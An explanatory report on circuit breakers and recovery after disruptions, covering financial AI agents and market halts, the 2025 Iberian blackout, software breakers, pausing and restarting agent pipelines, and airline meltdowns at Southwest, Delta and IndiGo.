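The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, published a survey of financial firms in October 2026 with similar results. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports how many respondents used agents at each level of independence.

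| How the firm uses agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within set restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover many kinds of financial work and count firms, so they do not show how much money the agents control. In November the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in the most important financial functions was still limited. It also warned that even if all agents worked as intended, they could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond.

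Amateur investors may be adopting AI agents sooner than trading firms. Wang and Saxena cite a figure from Robinhood, a US share-trading app, that AI agents were trading more than 150,000 accounts by September 2026. They do not give the value of those accounts, so it is unclear how close such agents are to the 5% of the market that Kohli assumed.

The Bank is studying herding directly with Germany's central bank (the Bundesbank) and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market for comparing portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn how the language models interpret information and respond to constraints, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. They also plan to examine stressed markets and test ways of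 changing the managers' behaviour.

The comparison could fill an important gap in Kohli's work, whose agents only follow rules. If real language models cut their shareholdings together even without a common risk rule, varying the rules' parameters would protect markets less than Kohli's simulation suggests. Breeden says the work can also explore whether to build public policy aims into the agents' objectives and whether markets need a way to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a collapse.

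## Setting a circuit breaker: threshold, scope, pause and restart

The trading cap in Kohli's simulation slowed the agents down when they traded too heavily. A circuit breaker can stop activity altogether, including useful activity. Whoever sets one has to decide what measure and level will trigger it, what it will stop, how long the pause will last, and how activity will restart. US share markets have detailed rules on all four, and exchanges have rewritten several of them after failures.

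### The US rules in 2026

US exchanges can halt all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough below its previous close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists three levels of decline that can trigger a halt.

| Fall in the index | When the halt can start | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | 9:30 a.m. to 3:25 p.m. | Trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
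| 20% | Any time in the trading day | Trading stops until the next day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If the market reopens after a 7% halt and keeps falling, trading continues until the market is down 13%.

Exchanges also set price bands for individual shares, under a plan called "limit up-limit down" (LULD). The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) explains that the bands lie a fixed percentage above and below a share's average price over the previous five minutes, and that no trade may take place outside them. The percentage is 5% for most large companies and 10% for most smaller ones, with wider bands for very low-priced shares. With a 5% band, a share that has averaged $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25.

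A 15-second "limit state" begins if the lowest asking price falls to the lower band or the highest bid rises to the upper band. Trading in the share then pauses for five minutes unless somebody takes or cancels the order at the band within those 15 seconds.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, so about nine in ten limit states ended without a pause. Advisers to the US regulators had hoped for this after the 2010 crash. They preferred bands to plain pauses because a share could leave the limit state as soon as a willing buyer appeared, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The count does not show how many crashes the bands prevented, since a limit state also ends when a trader cancels the order.

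The market-wide halts began as a trial, and the SEC made them permanent in March 2022 with its order on *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022). The price bands did not change substantively in 2025. The main change in 2026 is for overnight trading, which US exchanges start on 6 December, as ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports. New bands apply from the same date between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m.

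The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets these bands at 20%. They use two starting prices, the official close and the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., because companies often publish news after the close. If a share closes at $50 and then trades at $48, overnight trades must stay between $38.40 and $60. The exchange that lists the share may halt trading in it, but reaching a band does not trigger a pause automatically. Any halt lasts for the rest of the night because, the SEC reasons, more buyers and sellers are likely to be present in the next session.

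### What to measure, and where to trip

The market-wide halt compares the index with a fixed starting point, while the daytime price bands follow each share's five-minute average price, so the two catch different faults. If a large company's share falls by 1% a minute, the average stays only a few per cent above the price, which never reaches the 5% band. After half an hour the share has lost 26%. A fixed starting point would catch that slide but would respond late to a sudden drop after a day of gains. An operator who compares each hour's error rate only with the previous hour's can miss slow deterioration in the same way, and can prevent this by also comparing it with a fixed baseline.

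The measurement also has to be current. The official S&P 500 uses the last trade in each share, and some shares do not trade until many minutes after the market opens. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* describes the effect on 9 March 2020, when shares opened sharply lower. Yum! Brands, for example, did not trade until 9:51. The index took a few minutes to reflect the lower share values, and the 7% halt did not begin until 9:34:13.

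A threshold needs to be well outside ordinary variation. Suppose an index's daily changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5%. The chance that it ends the day down at least 5% is about 2.3%. The chance that it touches −5% at some point during the day is twice that, because once it has touched −5% it is equally likely to finish above or below that level. A breaker set at 5% would therefore trip about one trading day in 22 even if nothing was wrong. At 7% it would trip about one day in 195. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve, so a breaker would trip more often than this at either threshold, but the example shows how much a small change in the threshold matters.

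The finance researcher Hui Chen gives similar advice in an interview with Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Chen would set wider thresholds in markets that are normally more volatile, and doubts that price alone is a good trigger, because a large fall may be a sensible response to bad news. Regulators should look for direct signs that trading has broken down. In the 2010 crash, one such sign was that 99% of the waiting buy orders disappeared. At Knight Capital, the sign would have been the mismatch between orders entering and leaving the router.

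### The case for a pause and the magnet effect

A trader who sends an order into a fast-falling market does not know how many others are selling or what the price will be when the order arrives. In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) use two models to show how this uncertainty can cause a crash. A market order executes at whatever price is available, and a limit order fixes a price before the trader has seen what others are doing, so neither solves the problem. Potential buyers may hold back even though they would buy if they had full information. A well-designed halt gives them time to get that information, so the market can absorb a larger wave of selling.

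One objection to circuit breakers is that traders can anticipate the halt. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) shows in theory that traders who fear being locked out may trade earlier than they otherwise would, which can make prices swing more. This rush is called the magnet effect because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes how a trading halt can become part of a feedback loop. Investors cannot adjust their holdings to news during a halt, so shares are riskier to own just before one. Some investors sell to avoid being stuck, and others will buy those shares only at a lower price. The lower price brings the threshold closer, which gives the remaining holders more reason to sell.

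Chen and colleagues tested these predictions on trades in E-mini futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached a halt, trading increased, further falls became more likely and prices became more volatile. Volatility rose faster near the threshold. A magnet effect would produce this pattern, but prices also tend to become more volatile in any steep fall, and the two explanations are hard to separate because the market approaches a halt only on its worst days.

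Other evidence points the opposite way. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that price moves tended to cool as individual Chinese shares neared their daily limits. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) looks at a small stock market in the crash of October 1987. Trading halts there reduced the next morning's surplus of sell orders and the initial loss, but had no effect on where prices ended up. On that evidence, a pause can make a fall more orderly but doesn't reduce the eventual loss.

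The cause of the fall matters too. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated falls that began with mistaken orders and found that halts and price limits work about equally well when they use the same price range and time range. It also warns that a halt on a whole index may sometimes cause a rush to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares such selling to a bank run, and its model suggests that a badly chosen threshold can start one.

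### Four market episodes

| Episode | Safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US shares and funds, 24 August 2015 | Price bands with five-minute pauses | 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds. The index never reached the 7% halt |
| China, 4 and 7 January 2016 | 15-minute halt at 5%, closure for the day at 7% | Both levels tripped on both days |
| US shares, March 2020 | Market-wide halts at 7%, 13% and 20% | Four halts at 7% in ten days, none at 13% |
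| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | No halt across trading venues | Exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of positions within a day |

China's breaker lasted four trading days. On 4 January the index reached the 7% level seven minutes after trading resumed from the 5% halt, according to an earlier version of the magnet-effect research by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017). On 7 January the market was open for only about 15 minutes in total. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also judge that the breaker failed.

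After a 5% halt in China, investors were only two percentage points away from being locked in until the next day, whereas the US market has to fall another 13 points after a 7% halt before it closes for the day. The magnet effect is therefore a natural explanation for what happened in China, but two days can't prove it. With a daily standard deviation of 2.5%, only about 11% of the days that reach −5% also reach −7%. If panic doubles the standard deviation, that share rises to 51%, and the chance that two days reaching −5% would both reach −7% is about one in four, even without a magnet effect.

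The four US halts of March 2020 were less dramatic. Three came within six minutes of the market opening. The index closed down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2% on the four days, so on three of them it ended below the level that triggered the halt. Trading still resumed each time without a second halt. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold, and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges' *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* is more favourable to US halts, as one might expect from an industry body. But it found that the firms that usually stand ready to trade were more reluctant to return after a market-wide halt than after a halt in one share.

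The cryptocurrency episode followed President Trump's threat of an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. The $19 billion figure comes from the data firm CoinGlass. Many crypto traders borrow to enlarge their bets, and an exchange automatically closes a trader's position when the collateral no longer covers the risk. Each forced sale lowers the price and can trigger another. A pause might have given traders time to add collateral, but if one exchange had stopped alone, prices would have kept moving on the others while its own customers could not react.

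These outcomes are not a fair basis for ranking the safeguards, because the shocks differed and the crypto traders had borrowed far more heavily than most shareholders.

### What to stop

A good reason to limit a halt to one share is that the rest of the market can keep trading. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that such halts may not improve trading in the halted share, but that in falling markets they helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares.

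Narrow halts cause trouble when the halted parts depend on one another. An exchange-traded fund is a basket of shares that trades like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep its price close to the value of the basket. On the morning of 24 August 2015, many shares opened late or stopped trading, so arbitrageurs could neither value the baskets reliably nor trade them. Some funds fell far below the value of what they held. They hit their price bands, paused, reopened with few buyers and hit the bands again. The 471 affected shares and funds averaged nearly three pauses each, and the total number of pauses that day was about 30 times the daily average in 2025.

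Halting everything avoids that problem only if the halt also covers the other places people can trade. Subrahmanyam's paper also considers a main market and a smaller "satellite" market, where prices become more variable as traders move there. US options therefore stop whenever the share market does, and the overnight bands apply to every venue open at that hour.

An operator of an agent pipeline can decide what to pause by using the map of which systems read which outputs. If a purchasing agent has gone wrong and only that agent is paused, the logistics agent will keep booking trucks for its last order. The pause should cover everything that acts on the suspect output. It should also block other ways of taking the same action, since an agent that can't send a payment through the usual tool may still be able to send it through a web browser.

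### When local protection spreads a failure

A breaker that protects one part of a system can push neighbouring parts towards their own limits. This happened on the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power.

The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls the blackout the first in Europe driven by excessive voltage. Power stations help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow in an alternating-current grid that does no useful work but affects voltage. When a station doing this disconnects, the voltage around it rises.

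Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the sequence. Shortly after midday, operators in Spain and France calmed two bouts of oscillation by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but these measures also raised the voltage. From 12:32 p.m. large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, so they also absorbed less of it while the voltage was rising.

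At 12:32:57 overvoltage protection disconnected a transformer near Granada, which cut off 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost another 727 MW near Badajoz, then 928 MW across several regions within about two seconds. Each disconnection raised the voltage for the generators that remained. By 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France had also tripped, and the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed.

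It makes sense for a single generator to disconnect at high voltage, which could destroy its equipment, but the settings were part of the problem. Spain allowed its main network to run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, compared with 420 in most of Europe. It required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. This left at most five kilovolts between the highest permitted operating voltage and the level above which generators could disconnect. Some generators disconnected below the voltage they were required to withstand, and some did so instantly, with no delay to let a brief spike pass.

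The grid had a wider safeguard, which cuts off some customers when frequency falls because there is too little generation. It worked as designed on 28 April but could not stop a failure driven by high voltage. Spain's shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to switch on the rest by hand and did not have time.

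ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, so better settings alone might not have prevented it. The panel recommends that generators respond to voltage directly, that shunt reactors switch on automatically, and that grid operators check generators' protection settings. It also recommends that operators investigate unexpected disconnections on ordinary days, when a wrong setting does little harm and is easy to correct.

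The same thing can happen among servers. Suppose ten servers share a workload, each is at 85% of capacity, and each has a breaker that removes it from service above 90%. If one fails, the other nine rise to 94% and all of them trip. The breakers have turned the loss of one server into a complete outage. Refusing the excess requests would protect each server without passing its whole load to the others. A short random delay before tripping, or a cap on how many servers can be out of service at once, would also help.

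### How long to wait

The right length for a pause depends on what has to happen during it. In 2010, a five-second pause gave trading programs time to place buy orders, but the advisers whose proposals FOW describes thought five seconds might be too short if major news broke. A 15-minute halt gives people time to check a rumour, call a client or find cash.

A longer pause should also increase selling before it begins, because investors in Chen and colleagues' model sell early for fear of being unable to trade. The effect would be strongest with a threshold that closes the market for the day, as China's 7% level did.

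A pause in a software pipeline should run on a timer only if waiting is likely to help. An overloaded database may recover as its queue empties, so a timed pause makes sense there. An agent that has accepted a false claim will still hold it in 15 minutes, so a timer would restart the same fault. In that case, the pause should last until a check shows that somebody has removed the cause.

### How to restart

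US share markets restart with an auction, as CME's futures market did in 2010. After a market-wide halt, trading stays paused for at least fifteen minutes. On the New York Stock Exchange, a specialist firm assigned to each share can run the auction by hand if necessary. On NYSE Arca, a fully electronic exchange that lists many funds, the opening price must fall within set limits called collars. If it does not, the exchange widens the collars and tries again five minutes later. This reduces the risk that a fund will reopen at an unreasonable price and immediately halt again, as happened repeatedly in August 2015. If a share has still not reopened by 3:50 p.m., it does not trade until the closing auction.

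Restart procedures need rehearsal because people rarely use them. Before March 2020, the market-wide circuit breaker had tripped only once, in 1997. IEX was struck by how many traders' programs nonetheless seemed ready for the halts that month. Some firms must now take part in an industry-wide test every year, according to NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026).

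Restarting the Iberian grid was harder. Crews tried to build up small working areas around local power stations, but several attempts failed and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring areas. Portugal's grid was fully restored by 12:22 a.m. and Spain's by about 4 a.m. Uncontrolled solar generation made the small areas unstable, so the expert panel wants clear rules about when such generation may reconnect. The panel also recommends realistic restart tests at least every three years.

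### The software circuit breaker

Programmers borrowed the circuit breaker from electrical engineering. In software, the breaker sits between a program and a service the program calls. It has three states: closed, open and half-open. Calls go through when the breaker is closed, just as current flows through a closed switch.

1. **Closed.** Requests pass through, and the breaker counts how many fail. If too many do, it opens.
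2. **Open.** The breaker rejects every request immediately, so the program does not waste time waiting and the service has a chance to recover. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open.
3. **Half-open.** A few trial requests pass through. If they succeed, the breaker closes. If they fail, it opens again and the wait starts over.

For example, a breaker might open when at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, wait 30 seconds and then allow five trial requests. Requiring a sample of 20 makes false alarms rare. If 5% of requests normally fail at random, the chance of ten or more failures in 20 is about one in 100 million. With a sample of only two requests, the same 50% threshold would open the breaker on nearly one pair in ten.

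A breaker also has to count failures separately for each part that can fail on its own. Suppose a database keeps its records on ten machines and one of them breaks. About 10% of requests fail, so a breaker for the whole database that trips at 50% doesn't trip. If the designer lowers the threshold to 5%, the breaker trips but also blocks requests to the nine healthy machines. A separate breaker for each machine would block only requests to the broken one.

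Five successful trials in the half-open state show only that the service can handle five requests. An overloaded service may pass them because the open breaker has removed its load, then fail again when all the traffic returns. Raising the traffic in steps, such as 10%, 25% and 50%, and checking for failures at each step is safer. Many breakers can also test a recovering service at the same moment, so their waiting times should be randomized, as retry delays should.

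### Pausing an agent pipeline

During a market-wide halt, traders may still cancel orders. A paused AI agent should likewise still be able to read records and withdraw requests it has already made. Other agents need a signal that it has paused, because an ordinary error message may lead them to keep retrying or look for another way to do the same thing.

The magnet effect could also occur among automated agents, though the evidence so far comes from markets. Suppose ten agents share a daily budget and all stop when it runs out. An agent that can detect the budget running low has a reason to spend before the others do. Reserving part of the budget for each task would remove that reason.

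Restarting paused agents differs from reopening a market. A share trade either happens or does not, so when an exchange stops, every order is complete, partly filled by a known amount, or still waiting. An agent's task often takes several actions in different systems, and a pause can fall between them. For example, an agent moving goods between two warehouses may have removed 500 items from one warehouse's record without adding them to the other's. There is also no auction that could settle all the agents' waiting actions at once.

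Before a restart, each interrupted action therefore needs its own decision.

| State of the action | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | A refund that the agent has not sent | Check that the reasons for it still hold, then send or discard it |
| Finished | An email that has gone out | Record it so that the agent does not repeat it, and correct it if it was wrong |
| Half-finished | Stock removed from one record but not added to the other | Complete the remaining step or reverse the first one |
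| Unknown | A payment request that received no reply | Ask the payment service what happened before trying again |

Actions whose outcome is unknown are especially dangerous because both retrying and giving up could be wrong. Designers can reduce the risk by giving each action a unique reference number, which lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and ignore it. They can also make a pause take effect between tasks, or after a short group of linked actions, which leaves less work half-finished than stopping immediately. A faulty agent can do a little more damage before a delayed pause takes effect, so an operator may want both kinds of stop and should reserve the immediate one for actions that are themselves harmful.

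Waiting actions also go out of date. Exchanges cancel some types of order at a halt, and traders can change their prices before the reopening auction. An agent that resumes from its saved instructions after three hours may try to buy at a price that no longer exists or answer a customer someone has already helped. Each waiting action should have an expiry time, after which the agent must check current information and decide again. Whoever authorises the restart can then release the unexpired actions in small batches, starting with the easiest to reverse.

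## Recovering after a disruption: what airline operations show

After a big storm, an airline has thousands of interrupted tasks to sort out at once. Aircraft and crews are in the wrong cities, passengers have missed connections, and more flights are due to leave within the hour. Airlines use optimisation software for much of this work, but they can still lose control of their operations, as Southwest did in 2022, Delta in 2024 and IndiGo in 2025.

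### How one late flight delays others

Airline networks are tightly coupled, and delays spread through aircraft, crews and connecting passengers, as the review *Operational Research* (2023) explains.

Suppose an aircraft has 15 minutes of slack at each stop, beyond the time it needs to unload, refuel and board. If it leaves 60 minutes late, its next three flights leave 45, 30 and 15 minutes late, and the one after that leaves on time. The delays add up to 150 minutes. If the crew of the first flight then moves to a second aircraft with the same slack, that aircraft's next three flights also leave 45, 30 and 15 minutes late. That adds another 90 minutes, so the one-hour delay has become a total of four hours over seven flights.

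For one aircraft, if D is the first delay, s is the slack per stop and D is a multiple of s, then

total delay = D(D + s) ÷ 2s

Doubling the first delay to 120 minutes raises the total delay from 150 minutes to 540. If the first delay stays at 60 minutes, doubling the slack to 30 minutes cuts the total to 90.

Each stop shrinks the delay, so a single aircraft eventually catches up. The greater danger is that one late arrival can hold up several departures. *Data-driven modeling of systemic delay propagation under severe meteorological conditions* (2013) describes a simulation in which a flight can't leave until all the flights it depends on have arrived, and congested airports add further delay.

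Delays can also turn into cancellations. The law limits how long pilots may be on duty, so a crew that is 45 minutes late at noon may be unable to fly its last trip that evening. The aircraft then spends the night in the wrong city and is unavailable for its first scheduled flight the next morning. Similarly, a passenger who misses a connection by five minutes may have to wait until the next day.

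### What a recovery plan decides

An airline can delay or cancel a flight, swap aircraft, reassign crews and rebook passengers. It usually decides on flights and aircraft first, then crews, then passengers.

Recovery software looks for the cheapest workable combination. De Bruin, van den Akker and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Airline Fleet and Crew Recovery through Local Search*, use a cost formula that simplifies to

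cost = Σ [oᵢ + D(dᵢ) + yᵢCᵢ] + Σ zⱼMⱼ

The first sum covers every flight i, where oᵢ is the cost of flying it with the chosen aircraft and D(dᵢ) is the cost of delaying it by dᵢ minutes. The variable yᵢ is 1 if the airline cancels the flight, which adds the cancellation cost Cᵢ, and 0 otherwise. The second sum covers every passenger connection j, where zⱼ is 1 if the plan breaks the connection, which adds a cost of Mⱼ, and 0 otherwise.

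A plan must also meet these constraints:

- Every flight that operates has an aircraft and a crew qualified to fly it.
- Aircraft and crews have enough time between flights, and start each flight where their last one ended.
- Crews stay within the legal limits on duty and rest.
- Aircraft arrive on time for planned maintenance.
- By the end of the recovery period, aircraft and crews are where the original schedule needs them.

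The cheapest plan isn't always the most punctual, because holding a flight may let connecting passengers board. De Bruin and colleagues tested the formula on simulated delays in the European network of the Dutch airline KLM. When they set the software to minimise late departures instead of cost, the average number of delayed flights fell from 45 to 27, but missed connections rose from 45 to 62.

### Why planning in stages can fail

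Suppose an airline can fix a problem by delaying a flight, which costs $5,000, or by swapping aircraft, which costs $7,000. The aircraft planners choose the delay. The crew planners then find that the delay would take the pilots ten minutes past their legal limit, and there is no spare crew. The airline has to cancel the flight at a cost of $40,000. If the planners had considered aircraft and crews together, they would have chosen the swap.

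The KLM experiment shows how large this effect can be. The researchers generated 200 disruptions in a network with about 500 flights a day. In half of them, many flights were late, and in the other half, an aircraft, a crew or both became unavailable for 6 to 12 hours. The table shows the results for the late-flight disruptions. Except for the share solved, the figures cover only disruptions that every method could solve.

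| Method | Disruptions solved | Delayed flights | Missed connections | Passenger-related costs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only delay or cancel flights | 64% | 42 | 76 | Baseline | Not given |
| Find the best aircraft plan, then fix crew problems | 64% | 108 | 66 | +47% | 1,163 |
| Plan aircraft and crews together | 100% | 44 | 45 | −42% | 16 |

The staged method had produced the cheapest plan of any method tested when judged on aircraft alone. But it rearranged many aircraft that the disruption had not affected, which created new problems for their crews. Adding a penalty for each change turned the 47% increase in passenger-related costs into a 3% saving. An operator who can't combine two planning systems can therefore still reduce the conflicts between them by making each one change as little as possible.

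The comparison puts staged planning at a disadvantage because the second stage could only delay or cancel flights, while a real airline would also try to reassign crews.

### How fast recent methods are

De Bruin and colleagues' method makes many small trial changes and sometimes accepts a worse plan to avoid getting stuck. Their paper also surveys other recent work. Wang and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Puchkova and colleagues (2026) plan aircraft, crews and passengers under detailed European duty rules.

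*Sparse-Dense Flight Copy-Based Interactive Mechanism for Airline Integrated Recovery* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number of departure times the software has to consider. The software first chooses aircraft routes using a few widely spaced times, then adjusts flights and rebooks passengers using closely spaced ones. The second step's results feed back into the first. The method can also have aircraft fly faster to recover lost time, but it does not cover crews.

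| Method | Test data | Solution time |
|---|---|---|
| De Bruin and colleagues | KLM's European network, about 500 flights a day | Under 30 seconds on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Artificial schedules with up to 30 aircraft | About 10 seconds |
| Puchkova and colleagues | Up to 467 flights | 79 minutes |
| Lin and colleagues | Real schedules of 121 and 372 flights | Over 68% less than a conventional method for 121 flights |

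The conventional method that Lin and colleagues used for comparison found no solution for the 372 flights. The times in the table cannot be used to rank the methods, because each one solves a different problem. De Bruin and colleagues also mention a system that the Lufthansa Group uses. Its developers, Davies and colleagues (2026), do not report how long it takes.

All these methods depend on knowing where the aircraft and crews are. In December 2022, Southwest Airlines lost track of some of its crews.

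### Southwest Airlines, December 2022

Between 21 December 2022 and 2 January 2023, Southwest cancelled or significantly delayed more than 16,900 flights, affecting over two million passengers, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2023).

A severe winter storm hit Denver and Chicago Midway, Southwest's two largest stations, where a quarter of its flight crews were based. The airline cancelled nearly all its Denver flights from the evening of 21 December to the morning of the 23rd, and nearly all its Midway flights from midday on the 22nd to the end of the 23rd. Southwest's chief operating officer told the US Senate that crews usually work three-day trips around the network (Watterson, 2023, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*). A crew that couldn't start in Denver therefore left flights elsewhere without a crew over the following days.

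Southwest normally cancels flights in batches, well before a storm. This time, communication between its control centres deteriorated, and staff cancelled many flights shortly before departure. Crew schedulers could not record all the resulting changes in time. Without current records, the crew software could not find replacement crews for the flights that needed them, so schedulers had to work manually.

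Murray (2023), the president of the pilots' union, told the same hearing that the scheduling systems lost track of some crew members. Schedulers had to trace them by hand, and pilots who phoned in spent hours on hold. Some crews had no hotel rooms to rest in before their next duty, which left more flights without crews. Southwest had pilots but could not match them to its aircraft. Between 1,000 and 2,500 pilots a day were travelling as passengers, and the airline operated 517 empty flights to reposition aircraft and crews.

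Passengers had similar trouble reaching the airline. The Department of Transportation found that Southwest's call centre was overwhelmed, and the airline's website warned of average waits of more than two hours. The department also found that Southwest sent some flight notices after the scheduled departure time.

Fortune (2022) reported that by Christmas Day the weather was improving and competitors were restoring their schedules, but hundreds of Southwest flights were still waiting for crews. In AviationPros' *Southwest Airlines CEO Bob Jordan Talks about the Holiday Meltdown* (2023), Jordan said staff had good plans for recovering overnight on the 24th and 25th. On the morning of the 26th, they found that the old problems remained and the airline was in worse shape than expected.

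According to Southwest Airlines (2023), the airline decided that day to cut its schedule for 27 to 29 December from a holiday peak of about 4,000 daily departures to about 1,500. Staff used those three days to move crews and aircraft into position. Southwest returned to a full schedule on 30 December with few problems.

### Was the optimiser to blame?

Early reports pointed to SkySolver, Southwest's software for reassigning crews. According to one press report, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, executives thought the task had been too large for the software to handle. Watterson later told senators that it had not stopped working but "fell down, so to speak" (US Senate Commerce Committee, *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, 2023).

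SkySolver could assign crews to future flights but could not work through a large backlog of assignments that had already failed. Its supplier has since added that function, and Southwest installed the upgrade in early 2023.

However, Murray told the Senate that other airlines had used the same product during the storm without trouble. The software also depended on records that schedulers were updating too slowly. If a record places a crew in Denver when the crew is in Baltimore, even a better optimiser will plan for the wrong situation. Southwest planned aircraft and passenger routes with a separate program, nicknamed Baker, which took little account of crews. According to Murray, the two programs could contradict each other, like the separate stages in the KLM experiment.

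Both witnesses had a stake in which explanation was accepted. Watterson called poor winter readiness the root cause, while Murray's union had warned about crew scheduling since 2014 and blamed management for underinvestment. An earlier failure that frozen equipment can't explain supports Murray. In October 2021, thunderstorms in Florida left Southwest unable to manage its crews, and it cancelled over 2,200 flights.

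The Department of Transportation fined Southwest $140 million for failures in refunds, notifications and customer service, but closed its investigation into unrealistic scheduling without a finding either way. Dawson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows*, looked for the cause of the disruption in public flight data. They modelled the four busiest airports and estimated hidden factors such as runway delays and the number of spare aircraft overnight. Those factors did not include crews, so they could not estimate how much the crew software contributed.

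Southwest has since spent more than $112.4 million on its network control centre, including software to help aircraft and crew schedules recover. The US Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) credits this spending with raising the airline's rank among ten large US airlines, since 2022, from sixth to third for punctuality and from eighth to third for the share of flights completed. The department waived the last $11 million of the fine in return for the spending. But Southwest's wider investment in its operations exceeded $1 billion, so the rankings can't isolate the effect of the software. They also don't show how well the airline would handle another mass cancellation.

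### Delta and IndiGo

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, according to a company filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024). At least half of Delta's systems used Windows, and staff had to repair each affected system by hand, according to Travel Market Report's *Delta Air Lines Still Cancelling Flights Due to Friday’s CrowdStrike Outage*.

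Delta's crew-tracking software then held up the recovery. The airline's chief executive said the tool could not process all the changes the shutdown had caused, CIO Dive reported. Fortune (2024) quotes the chief information officer as saying everything else was running again. Axios' *Delta struggles to recover after industrywide airline meltdown* (2024) reports that on the fourth day Delta was still cancelling about 20% of its flights, while American had cancelled 1% and United none. The comparison does not prove that Delta's crew software was worse, because the airlines may have had different numbers of damaged computers. Delta's recovery sped up as the backlog shrank. The airline later announced that the queue in its crew-tracking system had fallen by 75% in 36 hours and that cancellations had halved in a day.

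IndiGo, India's largest airline, cancelled about 4,500 flights between 1 and 9 December 2025 after failing to adjust its rosters to new limits on pilots' duty hours, according to Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test*.

The Tribune reported that an official inquiry blamed over-optimised operations, poor preparation for the rules, deficient software support and weak management. According to The Sunday Guardian, the rosters relied heavily on extended duties, aircraft swaps and crews travelling as passengers, and left minimal margins for recovery. For example, if a roster uses 96% of the hours that pilots may legally work and a new rule cuts those hours by 5%, the same roster needs 101% of the hours still allowed, and the airline is short of pilots even when nothing goes wrong.

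The new rules set off the failure but don't fully explain it, because IndiGo had time to prepare. The regulator had repeatedly told the airline to, according to Onmanorama's *DGCA panel submits probe report on IndiGo flight disruptions* (2025). The regulator had issued the rules, however, so it had an interest in blaming the airline's preparation. It fined IndiGo about $2.45 million, FlightGlobal reported, but acknowledged that the airline had restored normal operations fairly quickly (Sharma, 2026, *IndiGo flight disruptions*).

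| | Southwest, 2022 | Delta, 2024 | IndiGo, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Winter storm | Faulty security update | New limits on pilots' duty hours |
| Software | Could not clear a backlog of failed crew assignments | Crew tool could not process the number of changes | Inquiry found deficiencies |
| Staffing | Pilots available but in the wrong places | Many trips lacked pilots during the backlog | Rosters left too little spare pilot time |
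| Rule change | Not a reported cause | Not a reported cause | Central to the failure |

New software could have helped Southwest and Delta work through their backlogs faster. It could have exposed IndiGo's pilot shortage earlier, but the airline would still have needed more pilots or fewer flights.

### What recovery requires

Recovery has to start from an accurate record of where everything is. Southwest has since expanded the electronic tools that let crews contact schedulers without phoning. Operators likewise need to check agents' logs against outside records before restarting an agent pipeline.

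A plan also has to be ready before it is out of date. Suppose 5% of crew assignments change every hour. If the software takes ten hours to produce a plan, only about 60% of the assignments it started from are still correct when it finishes, compared with about 97% if it takes half an hour. In posts quoted by View from the Wing, former JetBlue executive Marty St. George guessed that Southwest's crew optimiser needed 10 to 12 hours. If this outsider's estimate is right, it would help explain why the airline's overnight plans kept failing. When a full plan takes too long, planners can solve a smaller part of the network or freeze some flights while the software runs.

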